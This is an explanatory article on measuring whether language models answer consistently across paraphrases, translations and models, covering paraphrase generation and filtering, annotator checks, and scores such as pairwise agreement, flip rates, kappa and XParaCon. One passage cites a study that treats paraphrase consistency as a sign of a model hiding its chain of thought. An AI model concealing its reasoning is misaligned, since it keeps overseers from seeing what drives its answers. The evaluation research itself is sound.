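# Measuring whether language models keep their meaning: consistency under paraphrase and translation, and agreement between models

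## What semantic reliability means and what is compared to measure it

Semantic reliability is the degree to which a language model's answers depend on what an input means rather than on its wording or language. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. People word the same question in different ways. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who writes "myocardial infarction" where a patient writes "heart attack". Neither expects the choice of term to change the diagnosis. To find out whether it does, researchers ask a model the same thing in several forms and compare the answers.

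A single question is enough to show the comparisons. The answers in this grid are fictitious; the right one is Canberra.

| Language | Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney |
| English | Which city is Australia's capital? | Canberra | Sydney |
| English | Name the capital of Australia. | Sydney | Sydney |
| French | Quelle est la capitale de l'Australie ? | Canberra | Sydney |
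| French | Quelle ville est la capitale de l'Australie ? | Sydney | Sydney |
| French | Nommez la capitale de l'Australie. | Sydney | Sydney |

The three English rows form a paraphrase set, which is an original question together with rewordings that should ask the same thing. A model's paraphrase consistency is how much its answers agree across such a set. Model A changes its answer at the third wording, which researchers call a flip. Model B gives the same wrong answer to all three wordings, so its paraphrase consistency is perfect.

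Cross-lingual consistency is the agreement between one model's answers to the same question in different languages. We can measure it here by comparing the answers to each English question and its French counterpart. Model A's answers match in the first and third pairs but not in the second. Both answers in the third pair are Sydney, which is wrong, so here too agreement doesn't show that an answer is correct.

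Each row compares the two models on identical input. They agree in three of the six rows, always on Sydney. This is cross-model agreement, and unlike the other two comparisons, it keeps the input fixed and changes the model. It doesn't show on its own whether either model responds to meaning, but it can help interpret the other results. If unrelated models all do badly on the same rewording, the problem may be the rewording.

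### Invariance, and where it applies

The definition has a compact form. Let f(x) be the answer a model gives to an input x, and let T be any change that alters the form of x and keeps its meaning, such as a rewording or a translation. A reliable system, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put it, should ideally satisfy

f(x) = f(T(x)).

Mathematicians call this property invariance. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families, and found that they often violated it. Researchers therefore report how frequently the equation holds over many questions.

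The equals sign means that two answers have the same meaning, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as equal. Two different names need not conflict. For example, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, do not treat a city and the country it lies in as contradictory answers to where someone was born.

The symbol f does not stand for the probability a language model assigns to a text, either. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) rejects the assumption, made by Poelman and de Lhoneux in work on comparing models across languages, that paraphrases should receive similar probabilities. It argues that paraphrases carry different amounts of information, and that theory gives no reason to expect their probabilities to be closer together than those of translations. That seems right, because an unusual phrasing is less probable than a common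 one whatever it means. A model can also assign a much lower probability to one wording of a question than to another and still answer both alike.

Invariance also makes sense as a goal only for questions with one answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania under one wording and Bulgaria under another has made no mistake. Elazar and colleagues left such relations out of their consistency scores. In creative writing and brainstorming, users often want variety, and Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) treat sameness there as a fault in *Artificial Hivemind*. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended requests from models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and compared the responses using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to the same request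 exceeded 0.8, while randomly paired responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

Researchers dispute how bad this is. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that comparing against responses to unrelated requests is far too easy a test. Even among pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, they found that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess sameness remains, but nobody has collected human responses to the same requests to show how much is normal. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the models have favourites. Of 750 metaphors about time that they collected from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5% used a river. Tests of semantic reliability should not reward this kind of agreement, so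 they mostly use factual questions, mathematics and classification.

### What semantic reliability is not

Consistency and accuracy can differ, as in the example of Model B. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) reports a real case, from tests of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, before and after about a third of its parameters were removed. When asked for the largest planet in ten different wordings, the full model gave answers including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. The reduced model answered six times that the largest planet is the sun. Its answers had become more consistent but no more correct. The example shows little beyond this distinction. Across 50 factual prompts, the same reduction lowered the model's agreement with itself from 0.440 to 0.232, and Flouro and Chadwick work at the company developing the compression method.

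A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open-source models, some general and some medical, and found that shifts in confidence between rewordings were only weakly associated with changes of answer. This gives little support to the idea that researchers could detect unstable answers from a drop in confidence, without rewording the questions. Many of the models also stayed overconfident even where their answers were unstable or often wrong.

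Faithfulness is agreement between an output and a source document that the user supplied, so a faithful summary of a report repeats the report's mistakes. Paraphrase consistency compares outputs with one another and needs no source.

The easiest confusion is with repeated sampling. Chatbots usually choose each next token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, so one prompt sent twice can bring two answers. Running the same prompt many times measures that randomness. A well-known technique called self-consistency makes use of it by sampling several chains of reasoning and keeping the most common answer. Tests of semantic reliability try to switch the randomness off and vary the wording instead. The usual means is greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. Flouro and Chadwick write the rule as

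a_t = argmax_v P(v | x, a_<t),

where x is the prompt, a_<t the tokens generated so far, and v ranges over every token in the vocabulary. If the answer then changes between two wordings, chance in the choice of tokens did not change it.

### What the common benchmarks score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the outputs. Accuracy benchmarks compare each answer with a reference answer and report the share that match. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a typical example. Its scoring has to treat 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number.

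Factuality benchmarks apply the same idea to claims about the world. SimpleQA uses short questions and grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which distinguishes declining to answer from making up an answer. TruthfulQA uses questions about which people commonly hold false beliefs, to test whether a model repeats them.

A toxicity benchmark gives the model prompts that may draw out abusive or hateful text. A classifier rates each continuation. The score reflects how often the model produces such text, or how severe the text is, and does not depend on whether the output is true.

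In preference benchmarks, a person, or a model in place of a person, picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. These choices are combined into a win rate or a rating like those used in chess. There may be no right choice. Jiang and colleagues gathered 25 human judgements for each pair of responses to open-ended requests, and the annotators were often divided.

All four kinds of benchmark usually present each item in one wording. Model A gets full marks if tested only on the first English row of the grid, but it would fail on the third. Averaging over thousands of items does not solve this problem, because rewording the questions can change which ones a model gets right while leaving its total nearly the same.

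### Deciding whether two answers agree

A string match is enough to compare "Canberra" with "Sydney". For whole sentences, researchers often use an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether the second of two texts follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). "Canberra, a planned city, is Australia's capital" entails "Canberra is Australia's capital", but the reverse is not true because the shorter sentence leaves out that the city was planned. Requiring entailment in both directions therefore tests for equivalence. The same test can check whether a reworded question has kept its meaning. Alkaeed and colleagues warn that embedding similarity is a weaker check because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar.

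The alternative is an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to grade an answer or decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Judges handle loose phrasing better than string matching does, but they make their own mistakes. Faghih and colleagues used four judges on their factual questions and accepted a label only when at least three agreed, including both OpenAI models.

Once each pair of answers counts as "same" or "different", the raw percentage of agreement can still mislead. Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each answers yes 80 times. They agree on 80 questions, 70 times on yes and 10 times on no. That sounds high, yet two models that answered at random with the same fondness for yes would agree on 68% of the questions: 0.8 × 0.8 for a shared yes plus 0.2 × 0.2 for a shared no. Cohen's kappa, the standard measure of chance-corrected agreement, asks how much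 of the remaining room the models filled:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the Canberra grid the two models agree half the time, but Model B says Sydney to everything and Model A says it in half the rows, so chance alone predicts one half and kappa is 0.

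### Where the tests came from

The idea is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a way to test programs whose output is hard to verify. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. On a large network, a tester can hardly confirm that a path is the shortest. But if the links run both ways, swapping the start and the destination must leave the distance unchanged, so a program that returns two different distances has a bug. A program that makes the same error in both directions still passes the test.

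*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language software with a testing kit named CheckList, which offers three types of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple examples with known answers. Directional tests change an input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. For instance, adding an insult to a customer's tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. Invariance tests change something that should make no difference to the output. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets about airlines, Google's commercial sentiment service failed on 20.8% of them. CheckList's notion of invariance is wider than semantic reliability. Changing "Canada" to "Cuba" in a tweet about a flight changes its meaning, and only the sentiment label, positive or negative, should stay the same.

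Elazar and colleagues narrowed the test to meaning. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 factual relations, so that "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" should both lead a model to the same television network. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which predate today's chatbots and filled in a blank from a list of candidates. BERT-large, the most consistent of them, gave the same answer to 61.1% of paraphrase pairs. It was right on 48.1% of facts in the standard wording, and it was right in every wording on 29.5% of facts, a measure now called strict accuracy. Elazar and colleagues also scored a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each relation. It was 100% consistent but 23.1% accurate, which is a strong reason to correct consistency scores for chance. A year later, *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) found that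 two multilingual models of the same generation, mBERT and XLM-R, came close to BERT's consistency in English but fell well below it in other languages.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied this software-testing method to more recent systems. They define a test as a rule that if one relation holds between the inputs, another must hold between the outputs. If the inputs are paraphrases and the outputs must be equal, the rule is again f(x) = f(T(x)). A 2023 version of GPT-4 failed one such test in an entailment task about a man who was playing music. It first answered, correctly, that the text left open whether he was performing, since he might have been at home. After a paraphrase, it answered that he was performing. Cho and colleagues ran about 561,000 tests of many kinds on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes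 2, and on average 18% reported a violation. They checked 937 of the violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. An automatic rewording can change the question, unlike swapping the ends of a path, which always preserves its length.

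## Making paraphrases that really ask the same question

The false alarms in Cho and colleagues' tests show why rewordings need checking. A rewording that changes the meaning of the question can make a model look unreliable when it has answered correctly, while one that barely changes the wording makes the model look more consistent than it is. Anyone who measures paraphrase consistency therefore has to produce thousands of rewordings and then show that they keep the original meaning.

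### Generating and filtering candidates

Faghih and colleagues first ask GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reword a question without changing its meaning. Each request also includes a cue. Some cues ask for a structural change, such as reordering the clauses, substituting safe synonyms or switching between active and passive. Others ask for a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

Without cues, a model asked for several paraphrases may keep producing the same sentence. Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, used paraphrase consistency as one of six signs that a model reasons without showing it. They asked Qwen3-4B for two rewordings of each of 200 questions and audited all 400 rewordings. For 138 questions, the two rewordings were identical.

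The next step removes candidates that are too close to the original. The filter calculates

overlap = words the two texts share / words in the shorter text,

and keeps a candidate only if the result is below 0.8. This is a blunt rule. "Name the capital of Australia" shares four of its five words with "What is the capital of Australia?", so its overlap is exactly 0.8 and the filter would discard a perfectly good paraphrase. The formula also ignores word order. A candidate that only moves a clause to the front scores 1, although reordering clauses is one of the cues.

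A filter like this is still necessary. In the audit by Singh and colleagues, eight of 50 GSM8K questions came back from paraphrasing unchanged. Greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same text, so these questions scored a perfect 1 for consistency. The other GSM8K questions averaged between 0.79 and 0.85.

Faghih and colleagues put each surviving candidate through two tests of meaning and discard it if it fails either one. First, GPT-4.1-mini judges, yes or no, whether the two questions could replace each other, imply the same things and carry the same assumptions. Then an entailment model, BART-large-MNLI, scores whether each question follows from the other, and both scores must reach 0.75.

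Both tests have weaknesses. GPT-4.1-mini checks paraphrases that it wrote itself, so if it misreads a question, it may write a bad paraphrase and then approve it. It is also one of the 13 models being tested. The other test uses an entailment model, but entailment is a relation between statements, which can be true or false. Since questions are neither, it is unclear what a score of 0.75 between two questions means.

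Other researchers check less at this stage. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, reword multiple-choice questions to test how stable a model's confidence is. They accept a candidate if it is not empty, differs from the original and ends in a question mark. If a candidate fails, the model tries again with a limit of 20 words. Their data include medical exams, and 20 words is tight for a question that describes a patient. They give the reworded question the same correct answer as the original, although these checks would not reject a rewording that asks something else.

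### Round-trip translation

An older way to paraphrase a question is to translate it into another language and back. This needs no instructions about style, and it often changes the words and their order. But it can also change the question when one language makes a distinction that the other doesn't. For example, Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so after translating "Tom and Anna each bought a ticket. How much did she pay?" into Turkish and back, the second sentence can become "How much did he pay?", which may have a different answer.

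Either translation in a round trip can also change the meaning. If each keeps the meaning 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the round trip keeps it 94% of the time. Better translation reduces this risk but tends to produce wording close to the original, which an overlap filter would then remove. Faghih and colleagues and the other 2026 studies in this section instead prompt a language model directly, which at least lets them state what must stay the same. Their choice is only weak evidence against round-trip translation, since none of them compared the two methods.

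### What the human check measures

To validate their filters, Faghih and colleagues asked five annotators whether the two questions in each of 1,252 pairs "ask the exact same thing". Agreement was 92.4% on GSM8K, 94.6% on MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems), 96.9% on SimpleQA and 98.0% on TruthfulQA.

These percentages measure how often the annotators agreed with the pipeline. Faghih and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another. They take the percentages to show that the retained paraphrases preserve meaning, which suggests that the annotated pairs had already passed the filters. If so, the annotators rejected between 2% and 7.6% of the paraphrases that the pipeline had accepted.

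That sounds low, but each question has several paraphrases. If a share p of paraphrases is bad and the errors are independent, the probability that a set of k paraphrases contains at least one bad member is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

In sets of five paraphrases, an error rate of 2% would leave 10% of the sets with at least one bad paraphrase, and a rate of 8% would leave 34%. The actual sets were larger. GSM8K questions had 8.44 paraphrases on average, and with 7.6% of them bad, about 49% of the sets would contain at least one bad paraphrase.

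This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that errors are independent. An ambiguous question is likely to produce several bad paraphrases, which concentrates the errors in fewer sets. If the paraphrases in each set were either all bad or all good, only 7.6% of the sets would be affected. The true figure for GSM8K should lie between 7.6% and 49%, and counting the rejected pairs by question would narrow that range.

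How much a bad paraphrase matters depends on the score. One bad paraphrase in eight rarely changes the most common answer across a set. Strict accuracy is much more sensitive to bad paraphrases, because a single wrong answer fails the whole set.

Faghih and colleagues tested whether stricter filtering would change their results. When a second judge such as GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, agreement with the annotators on GSM8K rose to about 97.7%. At that error rate, and with the 7.3 paraphrases per question that GPT-5 left, the formula implies that 16% of sets contain a bad paraphrase. Judges differ greatly in strictness, though. With GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, only 4.37 paraphrases per question remained, about half of the original number. The annotators had rejected fewer than one in twelve, so GPT-5.4-mini probably rejected many good ones.

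Faghih and colleagues report that the main patterns held under all three filters, but the effect of filtering varied between models. They counted how often a model's answer to the original wording differed from its most common answer across the paraphrases. With GPT-5 as second judge, this rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. For Llama-3 8B, a much weaker model, it barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. Bad paraphrases may therefore account for much of the small instability that strong models show on GSM8K. However, filtering also made the sets of paraphrases smaller, which may explain some of the drop.

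### Using disagreement with the label to find bad paraphrases

In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) propose a cheaper check that uses the tested models themselves. They took theorems from Mathlib, a library of mathematical proofs verified by the program Lean, and stated them in English. GPT-4o reworded each theorem in up to eight ways, for instance by replacing "prime" with its definition or turning √x ≥ 0 into 0 ≤ √x. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3, judged every version TRUE or FALSE. All the theorems are true, so FALSE counts as an error.

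The audit flags a rewording if at least six of the nine models get it wrong after getting the original right. Thomas and Thomas call this unanimity, although two thirds of the models suffice. The reasoning is that models that get a theorem right seldom all get a harmless rewording wrong, so if most of them do, the new wording has probably changed the theorem.

Often it had. These are some of the faulty rewordings they found, slightly shortened:

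| Original theorem | Rewording | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| If a number divides m and n, it divides m + n. | A number divides a sum exactly when it divides each part. | The rewording adds a false converse: 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. |
| Zero divides a natural number if and only if that number is zero. | A natural number is divided by zero if and only if it is zero. | "Divides" has become division by zero, which is undefined. |
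| In an ordered number system, the square of the absolute value of x equals the square of x. | The square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. | The restriction is gone, and the claim fails for the imaginary number i. |

The converse error was common among rewordings of connectives such as "if" and "if and only if". Two annotators examined 30 items, including 15 of these rewordings, and after discussion judged seven of the 15 (47%) to be wrong. The sample is small, and if the 15 were a random draw, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. The annotators' initial agreement across all 30 items was only moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.47). Still, Thomas and Thomas report that the audit had flagged all seven wrong rewordings.

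They also ran a controlled test with ten statements from university mathematics, each with one correct rewording and one intended to be wrong. Eight of the rewordings intended to be wrong actually made a true statement false, and the audit caught all eight. It flagged none of the correct rewordings, which is encouraging, but with only ten of them, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about one in four.

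### The MathCheck reranking

Thomas and Thomas then audited MathCheck, a published benchmark that contains reworded school mathematics problems. They used four models and 129 groups, each with an original problem and a rewording. They flagged a group if all four models solved the original and at least three failed the rewording. Four groups (3.1%) met this criterion, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

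The reported percentages can be converted into the number of groups in which each model solved both versions:

| Model | Solved before removal (of 129) | Solved after removal (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 120 |

GPT-4o had solved three of the four removed groups, and the other models had solved none. The removal took GPT-4o from one group ahead of Claude Haiku to two behind. Thomas and Thomas conclude that the broken paraphrases had inflated GPT-4o's score. But the rule itself produces this effect, whether or not the paraphrases were bad, because it removes only groups that at least three of the four models failed. If only one model gave the expected answer, removing the group can only hurt that model. The new ranking is an improvement only if the flagged paraphrases were wrong.

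One of these paraphrases may have been fine. The original problem involves half an hour a day for seven days, and the expected answer is 35. The rewording says 30 minutes a day. All four models multiplied 10 by 30 by 7 and answered 2,100 without converting minutes to hours. Thomas and Thomas classify this as a serious fault in the paraphrase. But half an hour is 30 minutes, so unless the rewording also changed the rate, the two problems are the same and all four models got the reworded one wrong. Removing this group doesn't change the order of the models, since they all failed it, but it hides an error that a test of semantic reliability should find.

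### When models share a weakness

The audit cannot distinguish a bad paraphrase from a good one that most models misunderstand, so it flags both. The more often models misunderstand the same good paraphrases, the more of its flags are false. Suppose 3% of paraphrases are bad and the audit flags them all. If it also flags 1% of the good paraphrases because most models misunderstand them, about a quarter of its flags are false. If it flags 3% of the good ones, about half are false.

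Thomas and Thomas acknowledge that language models' errors are correlated, and they chose models from five providers to reduce the problem. They also calculate a 98.2% chance that at least six of nine models reject a bad paraphrase. The binomial formula behind this figure assumes independent errors, so correlation does affect it, although they say it does not. In a separate test with false statements, several of their models made the same mistake of accepting that two sets must be equal whenever their intersection equals the first set.

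Shared mistakes also distort any consistency score computed after the audit. If researchers drop every rewording that most models get wrong, they can no longer discover that a certain kind of wording causes most models to fail.

The audit can also miss bad paraphrases, because it detects only errors that make models depart from the expected answer. When Thomas and Thomas inspected 40 MathCheck groups by hand, they found faults in four that the audit had not flagged. In one, the original problem gives Alex's weight as 2 less than 4 times Grace's, which comes to 498. The rewording doubles Grace's weight one time too many, so its literal reading gives 998. The models still gave the expected answer, perhaps because they inferred the intended meaning or recognised the problem.

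The audit is therefore more useful for choosing which items to inspect than for deciding which to delete. It costs less than $10, and a person can then read the few flagged items and a random sample of the rest. Where the content is mathematical, a formal proof can settle part of the question. Lean confirms that a ≥ b and b ≤ a are equivalent by definition, and it refutes the false converse in the table with a counterexample. But it works on formulas, so somebody must first decide which formula an English sentence expresses. For Alex's weight, Lean proved only that 998 is not 498. Thomas and Thomas's 18 Lean proofs cover examples, not all 657 rewordings.

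### Whether exact paraphrase exists

Even careful readers can disagree about whether two questions have the same meaning. Thomas and Thomas also fault MathCheck for changing "four times as old as" to "four times more than". Strictly, "four times more" means five times as much, but many people use the two phrases interchangeably, and the models answered as if they were equivalent.

Many linguists hold that any difference in form brings some difference in meaning. One such difference is in presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted. "Why does the colour red make bulls angry?" assumes that it does. "What, if anything, about the colour red makes bulls angry?" leaves that open. The correct reply to both is that bulls don't react to the colour, but the second question is easier to answer well because its wording suggests that the premise may be wrong. This matters most for TruthfulQA,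 whose questions are built around false beliefs. Faghih and colleagues told their LLM judge to compare assumptions, but they asked the annotators only whether one question could replace the other without changing the answer. The two questions about bulls meet that standard, so the 98% agreement on TruthfulQA does not show that the rewordings kept the false assumptions in the original questions.

Emphasis can have a similar effect. If nobody has sold the car, "no" is a good answer to "Did Anna sell the car?", but as an answer to "Was it Anna who sold the car?" it suggests that somebody else did.

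A paraphrase can also keep the same answer but solve part of the problem. Singh and colleagues found an example in a problem about a person with five pen pals who stopped writing to two of them. The paraphrase included the phrase "the remaining 3", so the model no longer had to subtract. A model that solves only the paraphrase may understand the original wording but be poor at arithmetic.

Xin and colleagues give a precise condition for a paraphraser that never drifts. Let T(· | x) be the range of rewordings it produces from a question x, with their probabilities. For practically every rewording x′ in that range, they require

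T(· | x′) = T(· | x).

Paraphrasing a paraphrase must produce the same rewordings, with the same probabilities, as paraphrasing the original. They accept that their pipeline may not satisfy this. Most pipelines are unlikely to, because small shifts in meaning can add up. Faghih and colleagues' filters compare each candidate with the original but not with the other candidates, so two paraphrases can each be close enough to the original and still differ noticeably from each other.

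Tests of semantic reliability need two questions whose meanings guarantee the same correct answer, which is a looser requirement than exact paraphrase. It is not enough that the questions happen to share an answer. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Where does Australia's parliament sit?" are both answered by "Canberra", but the answers would differ if the parliament moved. A workable standard is that the correct answers must be the same in every possible situation, not only the actual one. This allows differences of register, the level of formality that suits a situation or speaker. A model may explain a heart attack to a doctor and to a patient in different language, as long as the diagnosis is the same.

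## Scoring consistency when answers are short

Even when the rewordings are sound and the answers are short enough to compare directly (a name, a number or the letter of an option), researchers still have to turn the answers into a score. They have proposed about a dozen ways to do this, and the choice matters because two reasonable scores can rank the same two models in opposite order.

An invented test has ten questions, each with an original wording and four paraphrases. Model A (not the Model A in the Canberra grid) answers eight questions correctly in all five wordings and gives the same wrong answer every time on the other two. Model B answers every question correctly in four wordings and wrongly in one. The wording it fails is the original for two questions and a paraphrase for the other eight. Both models give 40 right answers out of 50 and score 80% on the original wordings, so they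 would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark.

### Agreement among the answers

Elazar and colleagues compare a model's answers two at a time. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

pairwise agreement = pairs with the same answer / (n(n − 1)/2).

The score is the share of answer pairs that match, from 0 when all the answers differ to 1 when they are all the same. Five wordings of a question make ten pairs. Model A's answers match in all ten, so it scores 1. Model B's four right answers make six matching pairs, and its wrong answer matches none of the others, so it scores 0.6.

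Flouro and Chadwick use the share of the commonest answer instead. If a_i is the answer to the i-th of k wordings, then

PC@k(x) = max_a |{i : a_i = a}| / k.

PC stands for paraphrase consistency, and the mean over all questions is Semantic Stability. Model A scores 1 and Model B 0.8.

PC@k ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. If a model answers Canberra three times and Sydney twice, PC@5 is 0.6, and it is still 0.6 if one of the Sydneys becomes Melbourne. Pairwise agreement drops from 40% to 30%. Entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread, also registers the difference. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which tests GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, uses

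consistency = 1 − H / log n, with H = −Σ_a p_a log p_a,

where p_a is the share of answer a. The result is again 1 if all the answers match and 0 if they all differ. Model B gets 0.69.

### Departures from the original wording

Faghih and colleagues ask how well the answer to the original wording represents the rest. They label each answer correct or incorrect, or "not attempted" on the factual questions. The commonest label in a set is the majority vote. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the original wording's label differs from the majority vote. Two flip rates give the direction of the change:

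right to wrong = P(majority wrong | original right)

wrong to right = P(majority right | original wrong)

The mismatch rate and the two flip rates all run from 0 to 1. Model B fails the original wording of two questions but gets the majority right on both, so its mismatch rate is 20% and its wrong-to-right flip rate is 100%. Its right-to-wrong flip rate is 0, the same as Model A's, but this is misleading because the majority vote hides failures on individual paraphrases. Model B fails one of the four paraphrases of each of the eight questions it gets right in the original wording, so a user who rewords such a question has a 25% chance of getting a wrong answer.

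The flip rates help explain how accuracy can stay almost the same while answers change. GPT-4.1 was right on 76.3% of the TruthfulQA questions in their original wording. The majority vote was wrong for 5.8% of those and right for 13.5% of the others. That is a loss of 4.4% and a gain of 3.2% of all the questions, so accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. The mismatch rate was 9.1% because it adds the losses and gains and also counts changes between a wrong answer and no answer.

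Faghih and colleagues also report the share of sets with at least two different labels. They call this the non-determinism rate, although the decoding is deterministic. The rate is 0% for Model A and 100% for Model B.

### Right in every wording, or in at least one

Three more scores from the same study count correct answers. Strict accuracy, which some papers call the Semantic Consistency Rate, requires a right answer in every wording, any-wording accuracy requires only one, and majority-vote accuracy requires the commonest label to be "correct". If the model answers c_i of the n_i wordings of question i correctly, then over N questions

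A_strict = (1/N) × number of questions with c_i = n_i

A_any = (1/N) × number of questions with c_i ≥ 1.

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, scores the spread of accuracy instead. His multiple-choice questions come in three wordings, and he presents each wording with its options in eight different orders. The accuracy of a wording is the share of the eight orders that the model gets right. He takes the standard deviation (SD) of the three accuracies, averages it over n questions and converts the result to a logarithm:

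XParaCon = −log2( (1/n) × Σ_i SD_i ).

Each extra point of XParaCon means the average standard deviation is half as large. On mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 5.164 corresponds to a deviation of 0.028, and Llama-3.1-8B's score of 1.924 corresponds to a deviation of 0.26. The lowest possible score is about 1.1, because the standard deviation of three accuracies between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.47 when it is calculated by dividing by the number of wordings. The score has no upper limit. Model A's XParaCon has no finite value, because its deviation is zero on every question and zero has no logarithm.

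| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 60% |
| Semantic Stability | 1 | 0.8 |
| Mismatch rate | 0% | 20% |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | 0% | 0% |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | 0% | 100% |
| Sets with at least two labels | 0% | 100% |
| Strict accuracy | 80% | 0% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Any-wording accuracy | 80% | 100% |
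| XParaCon (five wordings, one option order) | not finite | 1.32 |

Which model is better depends on its use. Someone who asked Model B each question in all five wordings and took the most common answer would always be right, while rewording would not correct Model A's two errors. But Model A is better for someone who needs to know which questions are safe to ask in any wording, because eight are safe with Model A and none with Model B.

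### Constant errors and constant refusals

Model A would score perfectly on pairwise agreement, PC@k, entropy and XParaCon even if it were wrong on all ten questions. Something similar happened on SimpleQA, where Llama-3.1 8B declined to answer 95.9% of the original questions and got 0.9% right. Its most common label covered 98.4% of the wordings on average, the highest share of any model that Faghih and colleagues tested. GPT-4.1, which got 38.3% right, had a share of 89.8%.

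*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* counts an unparseable answer as disagreeing with all the others, so a model can't score well by producing gibberish every time. It is less clear whether refusals should be treated the same way, because a model that says "I don't know" to every wording of a question it can't answer is behaving consistently and sensibly.

XParaCon has a similar problem. On mathematics, Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right only 34.4% of the time but scored 2.728, well above Llama-3.1-8B, which was right 73.8% of the time. Part of that gap arises because Choi kept only questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in all eight option orders for one or two of the three wordings. Llama's accuracy therefore always varies between wordings, and Choi did not select questions this way for any other model. A model that always picked the first option would score even higher. If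 each wording comes with the same eight orders, as Choi's notation implies, that model's accuracy would be the same for all three wordings and its XParaCon would be infinite.

To help tell whether a high score came from knowledge or from repeated errors, Elazar and colleagues split the facts into two groups. BERT-large's pairwise agreement was 65.2% on facts it got right in at least one wording and 48.1% on facts it never got right.

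Other scores measure agreement in correctness alone. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, define PromptSensiScore, which for each question is

S = Σ |Y_i − Y_j| / (n(n − 1)/2),

summed over all pairs of prompts, where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the share of pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong: 0 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B. They averaged it over the questions in each dataset and tested Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and other open models with 12 versions of the instructions around each question. Llama3-70B-Instruct was the most robust.

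Zhuo and colleagues generally take an average below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness. But accuracy limits this score. If a model's average accuracy is a, the average of S can't exceed

2a(1 − a) × n/(n − 1).

With 12 prompts, the limit is 0.084 for a model with 96% accuracy. That model passes the threshold no matter how its errors are distributed, as does a model with 4% accuracy.

### What counts as the same answer

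Labels hide some changes of answer. If a model says Sydney to one wording and Melbourne to the next, both answers are "incorrect" and the labels agree. Faghih and colleagues therefore scored the mathematics sets a second time, counting different numbers as different answers. These are the average shares of the commonest result on MATH-500:

| Model | Right or wrong | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|
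| GPT-4.1 | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.1% | 69.3% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 90.6% | 73.8% |

The last three models look almost equally consistent when scored by correctness, but their scores differ widely and their order reverses when they are scored by answer. GPT-4.1's score hardly changes because it makes few errors. Faghih and colleagues didn't rescore the factual sets, where weak models probably change their answers more often than the correctness labels show.

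Comparing exact strings causes the opposite error by counting "42" and "The answer is 42" as different answers. Flouro and Chadwick report a Semantic Stability of only 0.296 for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K and say that its answers were scattered across formats. A score like this partly measures how well the researchers extract the answer from the text around it.

### Floors and guessing

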